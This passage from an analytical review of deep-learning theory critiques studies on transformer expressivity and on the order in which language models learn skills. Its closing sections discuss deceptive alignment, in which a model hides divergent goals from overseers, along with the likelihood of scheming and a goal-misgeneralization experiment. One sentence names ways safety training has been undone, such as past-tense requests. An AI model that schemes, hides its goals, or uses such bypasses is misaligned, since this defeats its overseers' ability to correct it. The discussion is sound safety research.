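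| Theory | Picture of a transformer | Correct | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Counts earlier positions that meet a condition | 16 of 19 | Looking up an item; one-step induction |
| Star-free | Each head attends to a single position | 15 of 19 | Majority; looking up an item; longer induction |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | Majority; addition; longer induction |
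| BAPO | Passes limited information from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | Majority; parity; longer induction |
| TC⁰ | AC⁰ circuit with added gates that compare sums | 10 of 19 | Parity; addition; deeply nested brackets |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | 10 of 19 | Same as TC⁰ |
| Sensitivity | Hard if flipping single bits often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | Combining several looked-up items; addition |

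Transformers failed on 11 of the 19 tasks, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right on 11, more than either TC⁰ or MPC. The two theories' predictions were also identical on every task, so no result could have favoured one over the other.

The failures are informative because they match what each theory leaves out. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO don't let attention average over the whole input, so they predict that majority votes are hard, but transformers learned them easily. C-RASP allows averaging but doesn't let attention depend on content. It was the only theory that ruled out one-step induction, the task an induction head performs, and transformers learned that too. Most of the theories that correctly allowed one step wrongly classed chains of two or three steps as easy too. The transformers managed two steps only on the shortest inputs and never managed three.

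Parity of the whole input shows how a correct prediction can mislead. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP predict that it is hard because their idealized transformers can't represent it. But the trained networks couldn't even fit their training data. There are only 256 possible eight-bit inputs, yet after training on 65,536 examples, the networks still had only 50% to 59% accuracy on the training data. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was learning, not representation, and that Sensitivity, the only one of the seven theories about learning, probably comes closest to the real cause. Networks could learn another task, checking whether a graph contains a given connection, when the researchers supervised the answer for every connection, which also suggests that training was the obstacle.

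The grading was generous because a transformer needed only one successful run out of 25 to pass a task at a given input size. The runs used five seeds at each of five training set sizes, and a run succeeded if it reached 90% on a scale where guessing scores zero. Parity of a few hidden bits passed, as all seven theories predicted, although at most one run in 25 succeeded for inputs of 64 bits or more. If each run had a 4% chance of success, a task would pass about 64% of the time. This standard is reasonable for testing whether training can ever find a solution, but poor for testing whether it usually does.

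*Sometimes less is more*, the other October study, compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks. It built datasets from parities and separately controlled how often each parity matched the label and how many bits it covered. Transformers did better than MLPs with unreliable parities, but worse with parities that covered many bits. Extra data widened the difference. The MLPs needed fewer parameters and less compute in these experiments, although an earlier theoretical result had suggested that a single attention head should find the relevant bits of a parity more efficiently than a comparable MLP. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and the two kinds of network used different learning rates and regularization.

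In one experiment, each input contained five small parities that matched the label 60% of the time and a larger one that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly. But neither learned to use the larger parity well when it covered ten or more bits, unless the small parities were single bits. Fresh data helped the MLPs find the larger parity. The transformers often did worse with fresh data, because they could no longer memorize the examples and still hadn't found the larger parity.

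## Whether language models learn in the order the toy models predict

Toy models make claims about the order in which a network learns skills, how long each skill takes, and the mechanism that spaces the skills out, and some of these claims could hold for language models while others fail. To check the order, researchers need skills defined beforehand, copies of a model saved throughout its training, and other models for comparison. To check the timing, they also need to measure the factor that supposedly determines how long a skill takes, such as its frequency in the training text, before looking at when the model learned it. To check the mechanism, they have to change the training, for example by delaying one skill to see whether another also comes late.

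Most of the evidence from language models concerns order.

### A similar order in ten models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which says that language models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining (the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text), and that simple skills come before the skills built from them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or translating "hello" into French, and chained simple tasks to make 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

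The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. A task's emergence time was the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy passed a threshold, usually 80%. Models first learned to copy text and work out what simple pronouns refer to, then to change between upper and lower case, then to produce word forms such as plurals, then to translate, and finally to do many harder tasks. The rank correlation between the orders for each pair of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, which are the same size, though one was trained mostly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code. The order therefore doesn't seem to depend heavily on the mix of data.

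The paper lists nine models, which make 36 pairs, but reports 45 correlations, which would require ten models. The tenth, Pythia-2.8B, appears only in the table of correlations. The discrepancy is harmless, since leaving that model out changes the average only from 0.81 to 0.82. The spacing of the checkpoints matters more. The paper gives it as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens are 50 billion apart. If a model learned two skills between the same two checkpoints, it appears to have learned them at the same time.

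The study doesn't test the toy models' predictions about timing. Emergence times varied from model to model, and the researchers didn't measure how often each skill was useful in the training text, or anything else that might determine when it emerged.

### Why the threshold matters

With a fixed threshold of 50%, the average correlation was 0.86. With a threshold of 80% that a model had to hold for three checkpoints, it was 0.79. The researchers also used relative thresholds, under which a task counts as emerging when the model reaches some fraction of its own best score on it. The average fell to 0.53 with a threshold of half the best score and 0.50 with a threshold of 80% of it, and some pairs of models hardly agreed.

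Liu and colleagues think this is because a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. If its best score is 10%, it passes the halfway mark at 5%. Some tasks had 20 or fewer questions, so one lucky answer could be enough. They think a fixed threshold marks the point where the model has a computation that works.

That is probably part of the explanation, but fixed thresholds can also make two models look more alike than they are. The researchers put all the tasks that a model never learned in a tie for last place. Suppose two models fail the same fraction $f$ of a large set of tasks, and learn the others in completely unrelated orders. Their rank correlation is still

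$$\rho=\frac{3f}{3f+(1-f)^2}.$$

If two models fail the same third of the tasks and learn the rest in unrelated orders, the expected rank correlation is still 0.69 when the failed tasks are tied for last. Some of the reported agreement may therefore come from which tasks are too hard, rather than from the order in which the models learn the others. Correlating only the tasks that both models learned would measure agreement about the order alone.

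Each model was also trained only once. However, Liu and colleagues cite van der Wal and others, who found consistent learning phases across dozens of Pythia runs with different seeds and sizes.

### Composite tasks that came before their parts

In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. There are only 38 composite tasks, so the 76 cases must count some tasks more than once.

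An exception rate of 29% is high for a hypothesis about dependencies, especially as the scoring favours the predicted order. Ties count as successes, and a model has to get both operations right to get a composite answer right. If its errors on the two are independent, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time scores only 64% on the composite, and it needs about 89% on each to reach 80%. The composite would therefore usually pass the threshold later even if learning the parts didn't help the model learn it.

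Some of the exceptions may come from how the researchers built the tasks. All three cases in which models learned a composite before both parts involved finding a first letter. In the example of the simple task, the model must find the first letter of a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it must find the first letter of a single word. The standalone task could well be harder than the step inside the composite. Liu and colleagues note that their dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, not necessarily how a model does them.

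In the parity experiments of Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, removing the basic tasks from the data stopped networks from learning the composite one. No one removed the simple skills from these language models' training text, so the only evidence that composite skills depend on simple ones is the order in which the models learned them. A composite skill might come later merely because it is rarer.

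### Predicting the learning curve of a composite task

The researchers also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without using that task's own scores. For each task, they took the prompts that a model answered correctly and averaged its internal activity just before the answer. This average is the task's function vector. They then estimated the composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to its own.

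They left out the tasks whose accuracy barely changed, which were the ones that involved reversing a word, and predicted accuracy on the remaining 26. The average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the typical error was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, which measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape but ignores its height. If the predicted accuracy is always half the true accuracy, rising from 0 to 45% while the true accuracy rises from 0 to 90%, $R^2$ is still 1. For the largest model, OLMo-2 13B, predicting composite tasks from simple tasks alone raised $R^2$ slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but increased the average error from 10 points to 24.

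The error grew for every model when the composite tasks were missing from the comparison. This suggests that composite tasks share something that their parts lack. Chaining two operations may be a separate skill that a model has to learn in addition to the operations themselves. If so, a theory that adds up the difficulty of the parts will predict that models learn composite tasks earlier than they do.

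The method needs correct answers from the model, so it reconstructs how the model acquired a skill it already has. Forecasting a skill the model still lacks would be much harder, and more useful for safety.

### Teaching logic before language

An experiment from August 2026 changed the start of training to see what happened later. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained four versions of a model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One version started from random weights. The other three first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbols:

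- formal derivations, which are step-by-step proofs built from 247 rules, such as inferring $Q$ from $P$ and "if $P$ then $Q$";
- artificial languages of matched brackets;
- simple procedures such as sorting.

Before moving on to text, the researchers discarded the parts of the model that convert symbols to and from vectors and kept only the weights in between.

They tested the models on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The version that began with logic reached 80% average accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the version that began from random weights. It finished at 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for brackets, 77.3% for no symbolic training and 76.8% for procedures.

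The version trained first on the procedures is a good control. It had about as much extra training as the logic version but ended up no better than the version with none, so the content of the first phase must have mattered. This hardly showed in how well the models predicted text overall. The logic and bracket versions had the same final perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token), 11.07, although they were seven points apart on the tasks.

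However, Cheng and colleagues had only one full run of each version, and Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments showed that the seed alone can make a large difference. Cheng and colleagues also kept a task only if at least one version with symbolic training reached 80% on it. This biases the comparison against the ordinary model, because it would exclude any task that only the ordinary model learned.

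If the result holds up, an earlier step can speed up later ones in a language model. It wouldn't show that language models normally pass through a logic-like stage, or that learning logic itself caused the speedup. Training on derivations also concentrated the weights in fewer directions. In the toy networks of Zhang, Saxe and Latham, starting from large low-rank weights removed the first plateau. A similar effect could have sped up language learning here, whatever the model had learned about inference. One could test this by giving a fresh model random weights with the same singular values as the logic-trained ones. If it learned language just as fast, the logic training would have helped only by changing the singular values.

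The finished logic version, with about a third of its weights removed, was as accurate on the tasks as the ordinary version with all of its weights.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Biderman and colleagues review other evidence about order, from studies supporting the claim that networks learn simple statistics first. Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks learn class averages before relations between inputs.

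Belrose and colleagues extended this to real data in 2024. They tested networks on artificial examples that matched the real ones only in their simpler statistics. Early in training, a network's loss on these examples fell because it was using only those statistics. Later the loss rose as the network began to use structure that the artificial examples lacked. This U-shaped curve is better evidence than a staircase because it shows which statistics the network was using at the time.

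In 2025, Michaelov and colleagues found that language models of different sizes and architectures first learn the frequencies of single words, then those of pairs and triples. The same year, Chang and Bergen found a small subnetwork in language models that forms early in training and predicts the next word from the current one.

Edelman and colleagues saw the same order in their toy transformers, but those transformers counted tokens within each input, whereas the language models had stored the frequencies of their whole training text in their weights. So the explanation for why the toy transformers learned pairs late, that an easy partial solution pulls attention to the wrong place, may not explain the delay in language models.

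Another objection is that networks may simply favour common patterns. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. Real text uses only a small share of these, but a typical triple still appears far less often than a typical pair, so a model has to be trained on far more text to encounter it as many times. A program that only counted would also get the pairs right first.

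OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, matches a toy model more closely. According to Biderman and colleagues, it seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions look roughly like its final ones flattened along their principal components. The theory of linear networks would suggest something like this, since a linear network learns the strongest components first. But Biderman and colleagues don't think it is clear which theory of simplicity explains the result, or whether anyone could have predicted it from one.

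### Sudden gains inside a smooth loss

Under the quantization model, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, sudden drops. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2025) looked for such drops in language models. According to Biderman and colleagues, the researchers split the loss by type of example and found breakthroughs in particular skills that were not visible in the smooth average.

A hidden drop is less convincing if researchers grouped examples by when their loss fell, because this would produce groups with sudden drops even if every example improved at a random time. It is more convincing if the group's loss also drops suddenly on new examples or in a second training run.

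The best evidence about mechanism comes from an earlier study by Angelica Chen and colleagues, on models that learn by filling in missing words. These models abruptly developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and soon afterwards their grammatical ability also jumped. Biderman and colleagues recount that Chen's team then changed when the internal structure formed, and confirmed that it led to the improvement in grammar. This shows that the improvement depended on the internal structure, but not whether leap, strength or frequency determined how long the wait was before each change.

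Anyone proposing a theory of mechanism will also have to choose its level of detail. Tigges and colleagues found that the general way a language model performs a task stays fairly consistent across checkpoints and sizes, while the components involved change considerably. An effective unit in a toy model may therefore correspond to a role in a language model rather than to a particular neuron or head.

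### The dispute over solvable models

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and which gave them ideas about atoms they can't solve. They accept that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but they expect theories of individual parts to be useful much sooner. They argue that the chances of success are better now than in earlier decades because researchers can test their ideas quickly by experiment.

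Their best example concerns network width. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, which makes tuning a large model very expensive. Theorists studied networks in the limit of infinite width and found a way to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting for a narrow network stays close to the best for a wide one. People can now tune a small model and reuse the result for a large one.

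This success shows that some theories of simplified networks carry over to large ones, but it didn't come from a model of stepwise learning, so it leaves open whether theories of stepwise learning carry over too. Simon and colleagues also expect the eventual theory of realistic networks to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". If they are right, a prediction that fails in a toy model might still be true of a language model, which would make it harder to use toy models to rule theories out.

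The UK's AISI is more cautious. Its research agenda calls for critical examination of the theoretical assumptions behind existing models of training dynamics.

I think there are four serious reasons for doubt.

Small language models can be poor guides to large ones, and toy networks differ from large language models much more than small language models do. Biderman and colleagues describe an attempt to forecast which passages a large model would memorize. Partly trained copies of the same model were better predictors than smaller, fully trained models, but neither was good enough.

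A single sentence of ordinary text involves many overlapping skills, and nobody has a full list of them. Liu and colleagues could measure only the skills they thought to test. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of learning needs a theory of natural data, which they list as an open problem.

**Standard initialization.** Toy models learn in the clearest steps when their starting weights are very small. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a standard rule gives each weight a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. But each neuron adds up 4,096 weighted inputs, so its output is about as large as a typical input from the start of training. Such a network therefore doesn't start near the saddle point where all weights are zero, which is where toy networks spend their first plateau.

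Zhang and colleagues saw later plateaus in networks that started far from any saddle, which weakens this objection. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that greater depth, noisier batches and penalties on large weights, all common in practice, strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions and behave well. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the model's output is nearly linear in its weights during fine-tuning, as in lazy training. If so, each component of the error shrinks exponentially at its own rate from the first update. With rates of 3 and 1, the components are half learned at about $t=0.23$ and $t=0.69$. The stronger component is still learned first, but neither is delayed while its weights grow. Fine-tuning could therefore follow the order the toy models predict without sharing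 their mechanism.

The order in which a model learns during pretraining may still affect the finished model. Biderman and colleagues cite research suggesting that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, and they describe many ways people have undone safety training, such as training the model further on harmless data or putting a request in the past tense. If fine-tuning changes relatively little, much of a model's structure must come from pretraining.

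### Goals and scheming

For safety, the most important question is whether any of this applies to a model's goals. Simon and colleagues divide the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology. They put goals under psychology, the level farthest from the theory they propose.

In the 2025 guide that suggested building these toy models, Coefficient Giving said that earlier discussions of how likely scheming is lacked a strong theoretical basis. It wanted separate estimates of that likelihood for pretraining, post-training and a single long run in which the model learns from its context. It also suggested that long-term goals might first form in post-training. Most of the toy models are closer to pretraining, so they may not describe the phase in which those goals form.

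*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one path to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides the fact that its goals differ from its designers'. Training is likely to reward generally useful habits, such as acquiring resources and hiding bad behaviour from overseers. Several goals fit the same rewards, and the inductive biases of training determine which of them the model carries into new situations. If the model has an undesirable goal and knows what its designers intended, it has a reason to deceive them. The paper rates this path anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on those biases and on how people deploy the model.

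The closest toy experiment is Elliott and colleagues' simulated mouse, which in most runs headed for the corner before it learned to head for the cheese. Whether it went through this stage depended on the training episodes. A mouse that always finds its cheese in the corner learns to seek the corner, and keeps doing so when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, heading for the corner has no advantage and the stage doesn't occur. Elliott and colleagues saw the stage when the cheese was in the corner more often than chance, but not always.

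Whether the mouse learned the wrong goal of seeking the corner before it learned to seek the cheese also depended on how quickly the reward shrank. When the reward shrank by 1% per step and the cheese was placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes, the mouse never went through the corner-seeking stage, but it often did when the reward shrank by 2% per step.

The experiment shows that a wrong goal can form as a stage of learning, but it doesn't test for scheming. The mouse doesn't know it is being trained and isn't hiding its goal. It also loses reward by heading for the corner, so further training corrects it. A schemer would behave well throughout training and lose no reward. Elliott and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training might favour seeking resources or control because this might be simpler for a network to represent than a separate strategy for every environment.

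The theories differ on which network training should favor when an honest network and a scheming one earn the same reward. The free-energy formula predicts the one with the lower learning coefficient. The low-hanging fruit prior predicts the one that training can assemble from useful pieces soonest, even if it is more complex.

A small extension of the mouse experiment could help resolve part of this disagreement. Suppose the grid also showed a light, and the mouse earned no reward in episodes when the light was off. Training would then not directly shape its behaviour in those episodes. With the light off, a mouse that had replaced its old goal would still go to the cheese, while one that had only learned an exception for rewarded episodes would go back to the corner. The experiment would show whether an early goal can persist after a later one is learned, although the mouse still wouldn't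 be reasoning about its training, as a schemer would.
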